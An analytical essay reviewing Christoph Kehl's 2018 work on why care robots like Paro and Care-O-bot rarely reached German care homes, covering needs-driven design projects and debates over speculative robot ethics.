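# Christoph Kehl on the ambivalent role of ethics in care robotics research

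## Why decades of research put so few robots into care

A care robot is a partly or fully autonomous machine meant to help people who need care or those who care for them. Engineers have worked on care robots since the 1980s, and Japan and Germany have put public money into them, partly in the hope of easing a growing shortage of nursing staff. In 2018 Christoph Kehl, a researcher who advises the German parliament on technology, asked why so few of these robots had reached the people they were meant for, and how researchers could do better. He argues that responsible development requires ethical reflection, but that professional ethicists lose influence just as research policy calls for more ethics, and that their more speculative scenarios tend to distort the public debate. He begins by explaining why the field has failed commercially.

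Kehl studied environmental sciences at ETH Zurich and philosophy at the Free University of Berlin, and took a doctorate in science and technology studies. In 2012 he joined the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). Technology assessment studies the likely consequences of a technology to advise politicians and the public, and TAB does this for members of parliament. The Bundestag's committees for research and digital policy pressed for a study of robots in care. Kehl led the project and wrote its final report, the Bundestag's *Robotik und assistive Neurotechnologien in der Pflege* (2018), or TAB report 177. That year he also published an essay in the magazine *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* and a chapter, *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* (2018), in Oliver Bendel's open-access volume *Pflegeroboter*. The chapter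 contains the argument about ethics, and most of the facts behind it are in the report.

### Three kinds of machine

The term "robot" has no settled definition. In the Bundestag report, Kehl uses a working definition with three features (a physical body, at least partly autonomous movement, and sensors) and groups robots by purpose.

| Group | What the machines do | Examples | Market as of 2018 |
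|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assistance | Feed, fetch, carry, lift | Feeding aids, hospital transport robots, household assistants such as Care-O-bot | Several feeding aids on sale; household assistants still research platforms |
| Social robots | Give comfort, or connect people with relatives and carers | Paro (a robot seal), JustoCat (a robot cat), Giraff (a video screen on wheels) | Paro about €6,000; JustoCat €1,545; Giraff about €7,000, with some 150 in use worldwide |
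| Mobility aids | Support walking, or help steer a wheelchair | Exoskeletons, robotic walkers, robotic wheelchairs | Exoskeletons €20,000 to €100,000, with 370 sold in 2015 |

Kehl leaves out surgical robots, prostheses, and household robots such as vacuum cleaners. The differences between the remaining groups matter when explaining why so few robots are used in care, because a machine that pushes food onto a spoon would fail for different reasons than one meant to run errands around a flat.

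### The record up to 2018

HelpMate, a self-driving courier for hospitals, and Handy 1, a feeding aid for people with cerebral palsy, both appeared around the start of the 1990s. HelpMate did fairly well, with about 100 units in more than 70 American hospitals. But more than 25 years later, Kehl writes, developers had produced a wide range of prototypes but had not yet achieved a larger market success.

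Figures in the Bundestag report support this. In a 2015 survey that Kehl cites, Bedaf and colleagues found 107 robots for supporting older people at home. Six were on sale, and the other 101 were still in development. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, manufacturers sold 4,713 robots for care and assistance in 2015, compared with 3.7 million simple household robots. For 2016 to 2019, it forecast sales of 37,500 care and assistance robots and more than 31 million household robots.

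Kehl uses two robots as case studies. One is Paro, which looks like a baby harp seal, moves its head and flippers, makes seal noises and reacts to touch. A Japanese research institute began developing it in 1993, and it has been on sale in Europe since 2009. Care staff use it mainly in group therapy for people with dementia. In the chapter, Kehl counts about 50 German care homes with a Paro. The report puts the figure at about 100 facilities by 2014, without specifying a country. Paro's developers originally designed it as a toy, and in Japan private buyers seemed, if anything, more interested in it than care institutions were.

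The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation has developed Care-O-bot since the 1990s as a helper for older people at home. Project teams tested it as a butler, a communication platform and a fall detector. In 2015 the institute presented the fourth generation as the basis for commercial products. The robot's first commercial success came in electronics stores, where an armless version called Paul guides customers around. In 2018 Kehl thought it completely unclear whether Care-O-bot would ever do routine work in care.

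### The argument from the vacuum cleaner

Kehl grants that autonomous care robots are complex and slow to develop, but thinks this only partly explains the gap between research effort and results. The care robots on the market, including Paro, are roughly as technically advanced as a robot vacuum cleaner. Vacuum robots sell in the millions, far more than Paro, so technology alone can hardly explain the difference. Kehl concludes that vacuum robots provide a benefit that care robots so far have not. He cites the federal government's 2016 report on older people, which similarly found that nobody had yet developed assistive technology for care that payers and end customers sufficiently accepted.

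Drawing on other researchers in technology assessment, Kehl argues that few robots reached care because developers followed visions of what was technically feasible and paid less attention to the problems of the people concerned. In this approach, called technology push, developers start with what is feasible and look for uses afterwards. In the opposite approach, demand pull, they start with the lives, needs and fears of future users and only then decide what, if anything, to build. In the Bundestag report, Kehl adds that technology push changes how developers think about users. If they assume the robot is coming anyway, they see acceptance as something to win and a reluctant user as a barrier to innovation. Under demand pull, acceptance is a condition that the technology has to meet from the start.

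The vacuum cleaner carries a lot of weight in this argument, probably too much.

One problem is the choice of Paro, one of the few care robots to reach the market, partly because it is simple. The robots that never left the laboratory are mostly complex, and we can learn nothing about them from a comparison with Paro. In the Bundestag report, Kehl himself attributes the absence of household assistants to their complexity. They are expensive and prone to faults, have to work in flats that were not designed for robots, and must never hurt a frail user. Safety rules also partly explain Care-O-bot's move into shops. Because of them, its short-term prospects lay mainly with the version without arms, which can greet a customer but cannot hand anyone a glass of water.

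Price is another possible explanation. Household robots brought in about $2.2 billion on 5.4 million units in 2015, or roughly $400 each, while Paro costs about €6,000. JustoCat's Swedish developers set out to make a cheaper alternative to Paro and sell it for €1,545, about a quarter of the price. They sold about 200 between its launch in December 2014 and January 2016, some 20 of them in Germany. The lower price did not open up a mass market, though a year is a short time and €1,545 is still much more than a vacuum cleaner costs. Sony sold more than 150,000 AIBO robot dogs before ending development in 2006. People do buy robot animals in large numbers, which suggests that something about the care market is limiting Paro's sales.

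One plausible reason is how care is paid for. German health and care insurers cover aids listed in official catalogues. According to the Bundestag report, these contained mostly classic devices such as hearing aids and electric wheelchairs. The few innovative products were almost all on the health insurers' list, which ties them to a diagnosis, and care insurance could not yet finance them. To get a device listed, a manufacturer has to prove its benefit, usually with clinical studies, as well as its function, safety and quality. Researchers in Australia had only recently started the first large randomised trial of Paro.

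The remaining buyers, the care homes, are often small and short of money. Kehl cites a 2011 economic study by Hägele and colleagues of two robot applications for care homes, which found that investment costs were high and few homes were big enough to afford them. The robots were expected to relieve staff and improve care, but under the conditions of the time those benefits would not have shown up in the homes' accounts. Kehl calls high costs and a limited market "certainly one of the reasons" for the slow spread of care robots. The chapter omits this concession and relies on the vacuum cleaner example instead.

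Kehl could reply that demand pull includes the demand side of the market. He defines it this way in the Bundestag report, so developers should consult manufacturers, home managers and operators as well as the people who will use the machine. On this view, a robot that no care home can afford was also developed without looking at the need. This defends part of his diagnosis, but it makes "technology push" cover almost every way a product can fail to sell. It also does not account for the insurance rules, since engineers do not write them.

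The comparison with robot vacuum cleaners is also odd, because they are themselves a case of supply successfully creating demand, as Kehl notes a page later. He therefore needs the narrower claim that creating demand through supply works badly in care. He has a decent reason for it, taken from the nursing researchers Elsbernd and colleagues, which is that people in need of care often cannot adapt much to a new device because of their physical and mental limitations. The owner of a robot vacuum can move furniture out of its way, but nobody can ask a person with advanced dementia to make a similar adjustment.

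Robotic walkers would have been a better example. They are comparatively simple, since they mainly need navigation, which already works fairly well, and many older people already depend on ordinary walkers. Developers had been building prototypes since the early 2000s, but by 2018 none had succeeded commercially. In the Bundestag report, Kehl treats this as a sign of how demanding it is to develop products for care. Several feeding aids, by contrast, are on sale. They make an enormous difference to people who cannot eat alone, which fits the explanation from needs, but they also do only one thing, which fits the explanation from technical simplicity just as well.

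### Did developers follow feasibility?

Kehl bases his claim that technology push dominated the field on *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“*, a short study by Krings, Böhle and colleagues (2012) for the German research ministry. Experts at a workshop had complained that existing assessments of service robots took only the push perspective, and the ministry asked the team to check. The team found that most of the scientific studies on service robots in care did. These studies focused on the hurdles to using robots, and much less often on what a good care arrangement would look like, meaning the whole setting of people, routines, rooms and devices in which care takes place.

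The main example Krings and colleagues give is a 2011 study in which Meyer used surveys and long interviews to ask older people, care workers and technical experts about their hopes and fears. Many respondents welcomed help with heavy housework but rejected machines that would replace human carers. Krings and colleagues credit the study for its detail, but object that its guiding question was still how to increase acceptance. Meyer largely took for granted that robots would enter everyday life on a broad scale.

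The review by Krings and colleagues is decent evidence about how researchers framed the subject. It is weaker evidence about why products failed, because they reviewed research and did not trace individual robots from the laboratory to the market. It also doesn't independently confirm Kehl's diagnosis, which he based partly on it.

In *Wie kommt die KI in die Pflege*, Maibaum, Bischof and Hergesell (2023) describe care robots as a "technological fix", a technical solution offered for a wider social problem, in this case the shortage of carers. They draw partly on their own empirical research into technology projects. Most funding programmes for assistive systems explicitly demand user-centred development, but Maibaum et al. report that feasibility still comes first in practice.

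A robot can only carry out tasks with clear rules, so engineers look for parts of care that they can break down into such tasks. They describe helping someone to sit up as a movement with a defined end point, which leaves out the talking, comforting and orienting that a nurse does at the same time. Teams choose care tasks, and often test subjects, to suit the machine. In one project a robot was supposed to fetch water for older people with limited mobility, but it could not open the refrigerator without their help. The team kept the scenario anyway because it posed a well-defined technical problem. Such projects typically end with a demonstrator, a single working robot unfit for long unsupervised use. Even after a successful trial, permanent use would often require extra staff or new billing procedures, which the projects are not set up to provide.

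This is the strongest evidence for technology push, but it is only partly independent of Kehl, because Maibaum and colleagues also cite Hülsken-Giesler for the claim that feasibility takes priority, and he co-wrote one of the expert opinions behind Kehl's report. Their account also suggests a correction to Kehl, who treats technical difficulty and technology push as separate explanations and finds the first insufficient. In the projects that Maibaum and colleagues describe, technical difficulty leads to technology push, because machines can handle very little of what happens in care and engineers therefore pick the problems that machines can handle.

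### Whether the diagnosis still holds

Kehl's sales figures and market cases date from 2018 or earlier. Maibaum and colleagues, who completed their article in late 2022, still described successful use in practice as the exception. However, they did not count the robots in German care homes, and their article is too old to show what newer machines, including humanoid robots, have changed. It is therefore unclear whether the diagnosis holds in 2026.

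If technical complexity was the main obstacle, more capable robots should spread through care homes even under the old payment rules. If they sell to shops and warehouses but still not to care homes, that would support Kehl's explanation, but also the rival explanation about who pays. Telling those two apart would require an insurer to cover the robots for a few years and someone to check how many go unused.

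## Developing care robots from the needs of users

Kehl's alternative to technology push is demand pull, which he also calls *Bedarfsorientierung* (needs-driven development). Developers in many other fields have long considered users early on, but Kehl thinks that doing so is more demanding in care robotics and that developers there have less experience with it.

Care includes washing, feeding, helping people to move and giving them attention. Some people who receive it live at home and need a little support, while others have advanced dementia and need someone around the clock. Their needs also change, so carers have to respond to each person as they are at the time. Kehl concludes that care is a personal service that can't be fully standardised, and that a machine will only be suitable if developers tailor it to a particular care situation. Many people receiving care are too frail to work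 around a machine that doesn't suit them. Yet in a review of social robotics that Kehl cites, Östlund and Frennert (2014) found that researchers had hardly considered older people's perspective and relied on stereotypes of their needs.

Opinion surveys do not fill this gap. In the Bundestag report, Kehl mentions two representative German surveys. In one, a quarter of the population could imagine robots caring for them. In the other, 83% could imagine using a robot at home to stay there longer in old age. Kehl thinks developers can learn nothing useful from either, because the questions are so abstract and most people have no experience with robots.

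### From the needs study to the pilot

Kehl's procedure has three elements and begins with an interdisciplinary study of needs, before any device has been chosen or designed. Social scientists, nursing researchers and specialists in work organisation observe daily care and interview the people involved, individually and in groups. They then describe the whole care arrangement and list problems that technology might ease.

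In participatory design, the team and the users turn this list into a concept together. One method is scenario-based design, which comes from the software industry. The team writes short illustrated stories in which invented characters use a machine, shows the stories to users and revises them, so that users correct the concept before anyone builds it.

The remaining element is a repeated exchange of knowledge throughout development, from product vision to implementation concept, prototype and pilot. At each stage technical limits, and later costs, force changes, so users, engineers, designers and manufacturers have to keep checking whether the machine still meets the need. Ideally the process ends with a product that improves care, but it can also end with the idea being discarded.

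WiMi-Care was one of the first projects to work out such a procedure. It ran from 2008 to 2011 with about €1.5 million from the federal research ministry. Sociologists at the University of Duisburg-Essen coordinated it. Their partners were the Fraunhofer institute that developed Care-O-bot, a company that designs user interfaces, and MLR, a manufacturer of driverless transport vehicles.

For the needs study, researchers spent a week in a care home. They followed two qualified nurses through their shifts and tried some of the tasks themselves. They also interviewed nurses, residents, occupational therapists and managers, then checked their impressions in a discussion with six nurses. The nurses had mixed feelings about robots. Most of all, they wanted help with routine work away from the residents, such as moving laundry and supplies.

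The partners then wrote twelve scenarios. In one, a nurse called Frau Petrova loads laundry bags onto a transport robot in the evening and sends it to the basement. After discussing them with developers, nurses and residents, the partners kept four. Care-O-bot 3 brought residents water and offered them games and memory training. Casero 3, a transport vehicle from MLR, carried things such as dirty laundry and monitored the corridors at night.

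When nurses tried out the laundry scenario, they found a problem that nobody had noticed in the drawings. The developers had mounted the laundry container 1.6 metres above the floor, so most nurses had to lift the bags above their shoulders or even their heads. The height made no difference to the engineers, and the nurses had not specified it clearly enough. Both sides had agreed to the same drawings but understood them differently, which is a good argument for repeated exchange between them.

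WiMi-Care is a weaker example of starting without a device. The partners wanted to move into practice quickly, so they planned to use existing robots instead of developing new ones. Some of the scenarios fit these technical conditions better than they fit the needs study.

### The care trolley and the lifter

Kehl's main example is the intelligent care trolley, which the same Fraunhofer institute developed over several projects. The trolley is supposed to drive itself to wherever a nurse needs it, supply materials, record what the nurse takes and restock itself. Kehl relies mainly on an expert opinion from the institute, which also draws on ten interviews with project partners, so his account is largely the developers' own.

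The idea developed from the WiMi-Care nurses' wish for help with supplies. At a two-day workshop in 2009, people working in different care settings sketched a robot that would follow a nurse around. It would open the right drawer on a spoken command, so that nobody had to touch it, and show patient records on a screen. The robot was one of the three proposals they liked best.

Hägele and colleagues then worked out the costs in their 2011 economic study. For hygiene, they wanted to stop nurses reaching into the trolley, so they gave it a robot arm that would take single items from the storeroom shelves and pack them. The arm was expensive, and they calculated that installing it in the storeroom would be more economical than mounting it on the trolley. They also found that a purpose-built vehicle would cost less than an adapted one. But they counted only homes with at least 200 beds as possible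 buyers. Only 126 of Germany's 11,029 care homes were that large, which meant sales of at most five to ten trolleys a year.

The SeRoDi project, which began in 2014 with about €2.5 million in public money, produced the first version of the robotic care trolley that was close to a product. Researchers studied how staff worked on a hospital ward and a care home ward, and found that the trolley needed some different functions in each. The team dropped the idea of giving it an arm because care homes have so little money. The prototype looks much like an ordinary care trolley. It finds its own way, stops for obstacles or drives around them, and has a tablet on which nurses enter what they take. At a one-day ethics workshop, participants raised the fear of surveillance, so for the tests the team assigned the trolley to one nurse at a time and collected no personal data.

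In 2018 it was too early to say whether the trolley helped. A hospital and two care homes were testing it, and the team planned to try each of two versions for about two months. Many projects test a robot for only one or two weeks, spend the first week on installation and training, and keep engineers on hand to fix faults. Effects on the work appear later, once staff have settled into new routines. The trolley is decent evidence that consulting users changes a design, but there was no evidence yet of better care.

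It is also a slightly awkward example for Kehl because delivering supplies is one of the easiest parts of care to standardise. The institute's other long-running project, a multifunctional lifter for moving people in and out of bed, is a harder test.

Carers told the researchers that they often left conventional lifters unused. The machines are bulky and hard to steer around corners, and someone has to fetch them and attach slings. The team designed a folding lifter that picks a person up from below, under the knees and shoulders. At first they wanted it to unroll a cloth beneath the patient, but this would have required a third arm and cost too much. Instead, the patient would lie permanently on a special cloth with loops that two arms could grip. The designers also kept the machine small and closed, because existing lifters, with their gallows-like frames, often frighten patients. The cloth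 is a clever saving, though it means the patient adapts a little to the machine, which Kehl wanted to avoid.

In 2018 the lifter was still a mechanical prototype without sensors, and nobody could safely use it with real people. It touches patients, so it has to meet stricter safety requirements than the trolley, including the law on medical devices. It also lacked a manufacturer, whereas the trolley had MLR, which already made driverless vehicles. The carers' complaints about lifters were at least as concrete as their wish for help with supplies, so the difference in progress probably had more to do with engineering and business than with need.

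### Why the early stages depend on public money

If developers take the needs study seriously, they cannot know in advance which needs a machine can meet. They may design, build and test something only to throw it away. Kehl argues that private companies rarely put much money into such a project at an early stage, so the state has to. A typical research project lasts three years, which is too short to get from a needs study to a product. The trolley had taken ten years and four projects by 2018 and was still not on sale.

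However, most publicly funded projects require an industrial partner. The Fraunhofer institute could not find one for the lifter, so it had to pay for the first prototype from internal funds. The requirement sensibly makes teams think early about who will sell the machine. But it also means that a manufacturer usually has to take an interest in a need before the state will pay anyone to explore it. This removes some of the openness that was the reason for public funding.

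### How much say users have

Involving users seems to help in health care generally. In *Nutzer\*innenorientierung in der Entwicklung eines Roboters für die Pflege*, a dissertation on a robot for the care of bedridden people, Nielsen (2025) cites Altman and colleagues, who found that products developed around users were more usable, effective and satisfying than products whose development experts led. The harder questions are when users get involved and how much of the product they can change.

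Nielsen worked on PfleKoRo, a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 with funding from the research ministry. The team consulted nurses, patients and relatives, and some of its members were practising nurses. But it started with a lightweight robot arm from the manufacturer KUKA, a model already used in rehabilitation, before it had a task for the robot.

In May 2021, 14 nurses from a university hospital and a care home discussed their work in three online focus groups. They said it was strenuous to turn patients, move them up the bed, hold their limbs and transfer them, for example into a wheelchair. They rejected robotic help with feeding for ethical reasons. The team then ruled out transfers and moving people up the bed, because both exceeded the robot arm's maximum load. Ten of the nurses ranked a shortlist of tasks by how much they wanted help, how often they did the task and how long it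 took. Turning patients onto their side and holding up a leg ranked highest, and the team developed the robot for these tasks.

The nurses on the team did have some influence, and helped to bring about a two-part attachment that supports the thigh and the lower leg at the same time. But the arm's load limit had already shortened the list they were choosing from. Help with transfers was also technically possible. Nielsen cites a long-term study by Kato and colleagues of a transfer robot in a care facility, where 60% of transfers needed two carers before the robot arrived and none did after eleven months. A team that had started from the nurses' problems might well have chosen a different machine.

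The nurses in WiMi-Care had mainly wanted robots for work away from the residents, while the PfleKoRo nurses wanted help at the bedside. The PfleKoRo team had decided beforehand to work on direct care for bedridden people, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Even in a careful needs study, the answers depend partly on what the organisers decided to ask.

At the end of the project, the team showed the prototype to nurses, patients and relatives, live or on video, and 82% said that they would use it or agree to its use. This is weak evidence that the robot meets a need, because the participants saw a well-prepared demonstration in which everything worked, and Nielsen suspects that they were unusually open to technology. Among the nurses, 23% expected no reduction in their workload and another 15% were undecided. The team had planned to test usability and efficiency but could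 not, because the pandemic delayed the engineering. In a review that Nielsen cites, only one of 102 studies of robots in care examined efficiency.

In *Technology or practices of care first?*, Krings and Weinberger (2025) report a similar "technology-first" logic in four technology assessment projects. Developers often paid too little attention to frailty, forgetfulness and personal preferences. One project developed a tracker to help people with dementia keep their freedom of movement, but nearly all of them eventually forgot how to use it, or that it existed. Care home residents forgot their walkers and held on to handrails, chairs and material carts instead. Staff pointed out that somebody would have to charge new devices, install updates and fix faults.

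Krings and Weinberger therefore call for a "care-sensitive" technology assessment. They borrow the idea of "tinkering" from the philosopher Annemarie Mol and her colleagues. People who tinker keep adjusting a device to their situation and their situation to the device. Kehl's procedure ideally ends with a product, but tinkering continues for as long as people use the device. This is a sensible addition, because residents' health changes in ways that no needs study can anticipate. However, Krings and Weinberger support it with only a handful of examples and do not test whether tinkering improves care. Tinkering also takes time, and the care workers in their examples already doubted that they would have enough time to look after the devices.

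Another objection is that users may discuss a robot at length but have no power over whether it is introduced. For *Pflege-, Therapie- oder Sexroboter?*, Graf, Maibaum and Compagna (2020), the last of whom had earlier co-written papers on WiMi-Care's methods, wrote eleven scenarios set thirty years in the future. They discussed scenarios with 44 people in five groups and reported on four: care for older people, childcare, psychological counselling and sex robots. Three groups came from robotics and related subjects, one from the social sciences, and one from works councils in industry, so carers and people in care had no group of their own.

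In the care scenario, two robots have won a government competition. A German model monitors patients and serves them, while a Japanese one also takes on nursing tasks. Most participants had reservations about robots as nurses but thought they were unavoidable in an ageing society, so they talked more about the conditions for using them than about whether to use them. They welcomed a machine that lifts people into the bath and spares a carer's back. They also insisted that carers should spend the time saved with patients and that nobody should lose their job, though some doubted that care companies would agree.

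The sense of inevitability is partly due to the method, since the scenario described a future in which the robots were already in use. But developers run the same risk whenever they show users a scenario. A nurse who sees a drawing of a robot collecting laundry can object to the height of the container much more easily than to the robot itself. Users in WiMi-Care did help to reduce twelve scenarios to four, so they could influence which uses went ahead, but a robotics project can do little with the answer that the ward needs another colleague instead of a robot.

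Users also want different things. Graf and colleagues advise developers not to imitate humans, because their participants rejected robots that threatened to blur the line between person and machine. Some of the people in Nielsen's study wanted the robot to have a face, a name or a human voice. Nielsen is wary of granting such wishes, and cites research finding that people feel less responsible for a task when the robot looks more human. Even after listening to everyone, developers have to decide which wishes to follow, and a needs study cannot supply the reasons for that decision.

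## Why care robots are hard to judge ethically

Kehl thinks those reasons have to come from ethics. Facts about people's needs do not, on their own, show what anyone ought to build. A needs study can establish that the residents of a care home would like company in the evening, but deciding whether to buy a robot or pay someone to stay longer requires a judgment about values.

Many economists define a need as a measurable preference expressed as demand, so a need counts only if somebody can pay to meet it. Developing technology to meet needs then means little more than developing it for the market. This works poorly in care, where the buyer is often not the person the machine is for. For example, a care home may buy a robot that patrols the corridors at night, while a resident with advanced dementia buys nothing. Kehl argues that responsible research should align innovation with social values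 as well as needs, and he therefore considers ethical reflection indispensable.

German social law uses "need" in a stronger sense. According to the Bundestag report, insured people have a right to care that meets their need, which assessors should judge as objectively as possible. This kind of need determines what a care home ought to provide, but only because parliament made its own value judgement about which needs give people a claim on others.

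Kehl follows the philosopher Armin Grunwald, who thinks ethicists should inform public debate and clarify moral conflicts, but leave others to resolve them. Even this modest task is difficult in care robotics.

### Judging machines that hardly anyone uses

Ethicists usually judge a technology by its effects in a particular setting. With most care robots, nobody knows the effects yet. A household assistant might let a frail woman stay in her flat for several more years. It might also lead her children to visit less often, because they assume the robot is looking after her. In 2018 such assistants were still research platforms, so nobody could check. Kehl points out that this is a lack of knowledge about the future, not a flaw in ethics. But it means ethicists must either judge an action in itself, whatever its consequences, or invent a scenario and judge that.

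The effects are also hard to predict because a new device changes the whole care arrangement. Kehl gives the example of the electronic patient record, which looks harmless. He cites Manzei's finding that it creates new constraints that lastingly change how nurses and doctors make decisions. According to other research in the Bundestag report, technical monitoring increasingly replaces nurses' own observation, and nurses often experience documentation systems as a means of control. Kehl expects robots to have larger effects because they move around and handle things, and homes may have to rearrange rooms and supply routes for them.

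This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence about electronic care records is weaker than Kehl suggests. In his magazine essay, he describes their introduction as relatively well studied, but according to a footnote in the Bundestag report, researchers have hardly investigated how electronic care reports and handover systems affect patient care.

Care robots are also too varied for a single verdict. The objection that Paro, the robot seal, deceives people with dementia doesn't apply to an exoskeleton, and unlike a lifting robot, Paro can't drop a patient. The Bundestag report therefore offers only a rough ranking, in which ethical problems grow as a machine gets closer to vulnerable people and acts more independently. A transport robot controlled by staff raises the fewest problems, a lifter controlled by a nurse raises more, and a robot that deals with residents on its own raises the most.

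If people wait until the effects are clearer, it may be too late to change much. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British technology researcher David Collingridge. Early in a technology's development, people can still change its course but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know more, the technology is close to the market and they have little influence over its design. When care workers first sketched the intelligent care trolley, they could have asked for almost anything, but they could not know how it would affect their work. Tests could begin to show this only once the team had built a prototype.

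Kehl still sees a role for early ethical assessment. In his view, the uncertainty about whether and how robots will enter care means that people can influence the outcome.

### What good care requires

In his 2018 essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (APuZ), Kehl asks whether robots can contribute to good care at all. He notes that in most industries, debates about automation focus on jobs, while in care they focus on what the work should be like. One reason is that many care homes already have so few staff that machines could hardly eliminate many more positions. The more important reason is that care depends on contact between people.

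Kehl takes his account of good care from nursing research. Nurses need general knowledge and established procedures, but they also have to understand the particular person, which takes empathy and physical closeness. They usually do both at once. For example, a nurse feeding someone with severe dementia also responds to their fear or pleasure. Dividing care into technical tasks for robots and emotional tasks for humans therefore doesn't work.

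Care institutions have encouraged such a division anyway. Since the 1980s they have increasingly organised nursing as a cycle of assessing needs, planning measures, carrying them out and evaluating the results. This helps nurses by giving them clear procedures and letting them use evidence, but it also makes care easier to automate. Kehl fears that robots will strengthen this trend and that homes will come to see care as only the tasks a machine can do, especially if this saves money.

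Kehl concludes that nobody can judge a care robot by its task alone, because automating one task may change the rest of the work. He argues that developers and care homes have to watch whether a robot creates or reduces room for relationships. Beyond that, he sees no general method, and he says people have to design the machine and its setting together. He writes that whether robots contribute to good care depends less on technical progress than on sensible changes to work processes and institutions.

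In the Bundestag report, Kehl turns this into criteria taken from an expert opinion by the nursing researchers Manfred Hülsken-Giesler and Hartmut Remmers. Using a robot is defensible when it gives carers information they can act on or frees time for the core of care, the personal work between carer and patient. Using one is questionable when it hinders that work by giving the two fewer occasions to meet, distorts it by sidelining feelings and relationships, or replaces it altogether.

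A transport robot that takes laundry to the basement seems easy to justify ethically, since nobody loses a conversation. One that brings residents water is harder to judge, because a carer who brings a glass of water may also stop to talk. The effect of either robot depends on what the home does with the time saved. The robot helps if carers spend that time with residents, but if the home cuts staff, residents may end up with less contact than before. Kehl cites Hielscher and colleagues, who doubt that homes have much room for further cuts, but he considers the question open.

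In Hesse, the law requires a care home to employ enough suitable staff. Robots can't count as full employees, because carers do social as well as mechanical work. According to the report, however, a home that separated the two kinds of work more strictly could use robots to help meet the requirement, and would need fewer people for the mechanical work. The same transport robot could therefore meet the criteria in one home but not in another, which makes the criteria more useful to a home manager or a legislator than to an engineer.

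Studies in the report suggest that Paro makes people with dementia more communicative, more relaxed and less lonely, and relieves staff. However, these studies have methodological limitations and measured only behaviour. Paro supports the core of care when a carer uses it to start a conversation, but replaces that core when staff leave a resident alone with it so that they can do something else.

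The distinction is sensible, but it leaves out one of the main objections to Paro. Critics say the seal only simulates emotional presence. If this deception is wrong, it may still be wrong when a therapist sits next to the patient and the patient enjoys the interaction. The criteria concern how a robot affects care, so they cannot settle whether the deception is acceptable.

The criteria hardly help when a robot lifts a fallen person against their will, because the person's freedom conflicts with their safety. The report discusses such conflicts using four principles from medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, promote their good, avoid harm and distribute benefits fairly. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) gives a drastic example of always putting safety first: a carer could keep almost anyone physically safe with a straitjacket and a padded room.

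The Bundestag report does not give a consistent answer. Its summary calls the case difficult and clearly rules out only degrading treatment, such as careless handling. A later chapter lists care against a person's will as an example of robots treating people like things, which it considers unacceptable. The same chapter says a robot must be able to stop or adapt when the person does not want what it is doing. Taken literally, this means the robot should leave the person on the floor.

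If someone who has fallen understands the situation and refuses help, it seems right for the robot to respect that, at least for the moment. It could call a carer and wait. The right response is much less clear for someone with advanced dementia, who may be unable to give or refuse informed consent. German law already requires a court to approve care measures that restrict a person's freedom, and the report applies this to a robot that holds someone upright by gripping them. But a court cannot decide each time somebody falls, so developers and care homes would need a rule in advance, which the report does not provide.

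### The home run by robots

Kehl complains that ethicists have spent too little time on cases like these and return instead to a future in which machines have replaced human carers. The best-known version comes from *In the hands of machines?* (2006) by Sparrow and Sparrow, a philosopher and an aged-care consultant from Melbourne. They imagine a home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who never need to speak to any humans except each other, relatives and community workers. Sparrow and Sparrow consider it unethical to "substitute robot simulacra for genuine social interaction".

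Kehl uses the term speculative ethics for arguments that start from a possible future, such as robots doing all the work in a care home, then treat it as almost inevitable and ask how people should respond. Readers worry about a machine that may never exist and lose sight of decisions that developers are making now, such as what data a care trolley collects about the nurse who uses it. Kehl takes his objection from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who criticised similar arguments about nanotechnology in 2007.

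Kehl also thinks that such scenarios give too simple a picture of care. They focus on isolation and leave out how people, routines and devices affect one another. A change in German care insurance illustrates what they miss. Since 2017, assessors have measured a person's need for care by their independence rather than by the minutes of help they require. Someone counts as independent if they can manage without another person, even if they use an aid. The ethicist Arne Manzeschke therefore fears that technical aids could gradually reduce the human help people receive. This could happen even if no robot were as capable as those in the Sparrows' home.

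### Who distorts the public picture

The media present care robots as all-purpose machines. Kehl cites a portrait of Care-O-bot, then still a prototype, as a universal genius that serves drinks, sets the table, fetches medicine and waters the flowers. Films such as *Robot & Frank* show humanoid robots looking after people. Developers also promote this image, and the Fraunhofer institute advertised Care-O-bot 4 as a "versatile gentleman". Kehl describes a public debate split between people who fear fully automated care and people who expect robots to solve the staff shortage within a few years.

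Kehl hoped that ethicists would correct this picture, but he believes that their scenarios tend to reinforce it. There is some evidence that they reach a wider public. Sharkey and Sharkey, both from the University of Sheffield, begin their 2014 magazine article *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?* by asking whether readers would like to be left exclusively in the care of robots. A commentary published by IEET, an American think tank, presents the Sparrows' home as the "Carebot Dystopia".

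But this doesn't show that ethicists changed what the public believes. Kehl cites a few examples from the media but no study of what people read or where they got their ideas. Films and press releases probably reach far more people than philosophy journals do. It is more plausible that ethicists failed to correct a distorted picture than that they did much to create it.

Nanotechnology also suggests that the problem can pass. Kehl cites Grunwald's view that ethicists helped make the public picture of nanotechnology more realistic during the 2000s. Nordmann accused nanotechnology ethics of speculation in 2007, so a field can apparently produce wild scenarios and still help to calm the debate.

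### What the scenarios are good for

Kehl agrees with Grunwald that the scenarios can clarify basic concepts and draw attention to basic moral problems. Someone who imagines a home without human carers may understand better what carers provide besides clean sheets and meals. But he complains that the scenarios give almost no guidance to people who have to design robots or decide how to use them.

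Robert Sparrow defended this kind of argument in a later article, *Robots in aged care* (2015). He agrees that any assessment needs a realistic understanding of what robots can do, but warns that technical progress may prove any pessimistic estimate of their abilities wrong. He therefore bases his case on goods that he thinks robot care puts at risk, including recognition and respect, rather than on the limits of current machines. He admits that human carers do not always treat older people with respect, but notes that people widely regard this as a moral failing. He also concedes that his claim about respect is more controversial than his claim about recognition.

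This is a good reply to part of Kehl's charge. In 2018 Kehl could dismiss the all-robot home as technically unrealistic, since robots still struggled to recognise and grasp ordinary household objects under real conditions. Better robots weaken that objection but not Sparrow's argument. Kehl agrees with much of that argument, because he too thinks machines should not replace human attention.

Scenarios need more support when they serve as predictions. In *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, Prescott objects that ethicists describe slippery slopes without showing how likely the slide is. His example is Sparrow and Sparrow, whose argument depends on the claim that robots will reduce human contact. He thinks ethicists should also consider what could stop the slide. The Bundestag report discusses some measures that might do this, such as minimum staffing rules and a right to choose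 between human and technical help.

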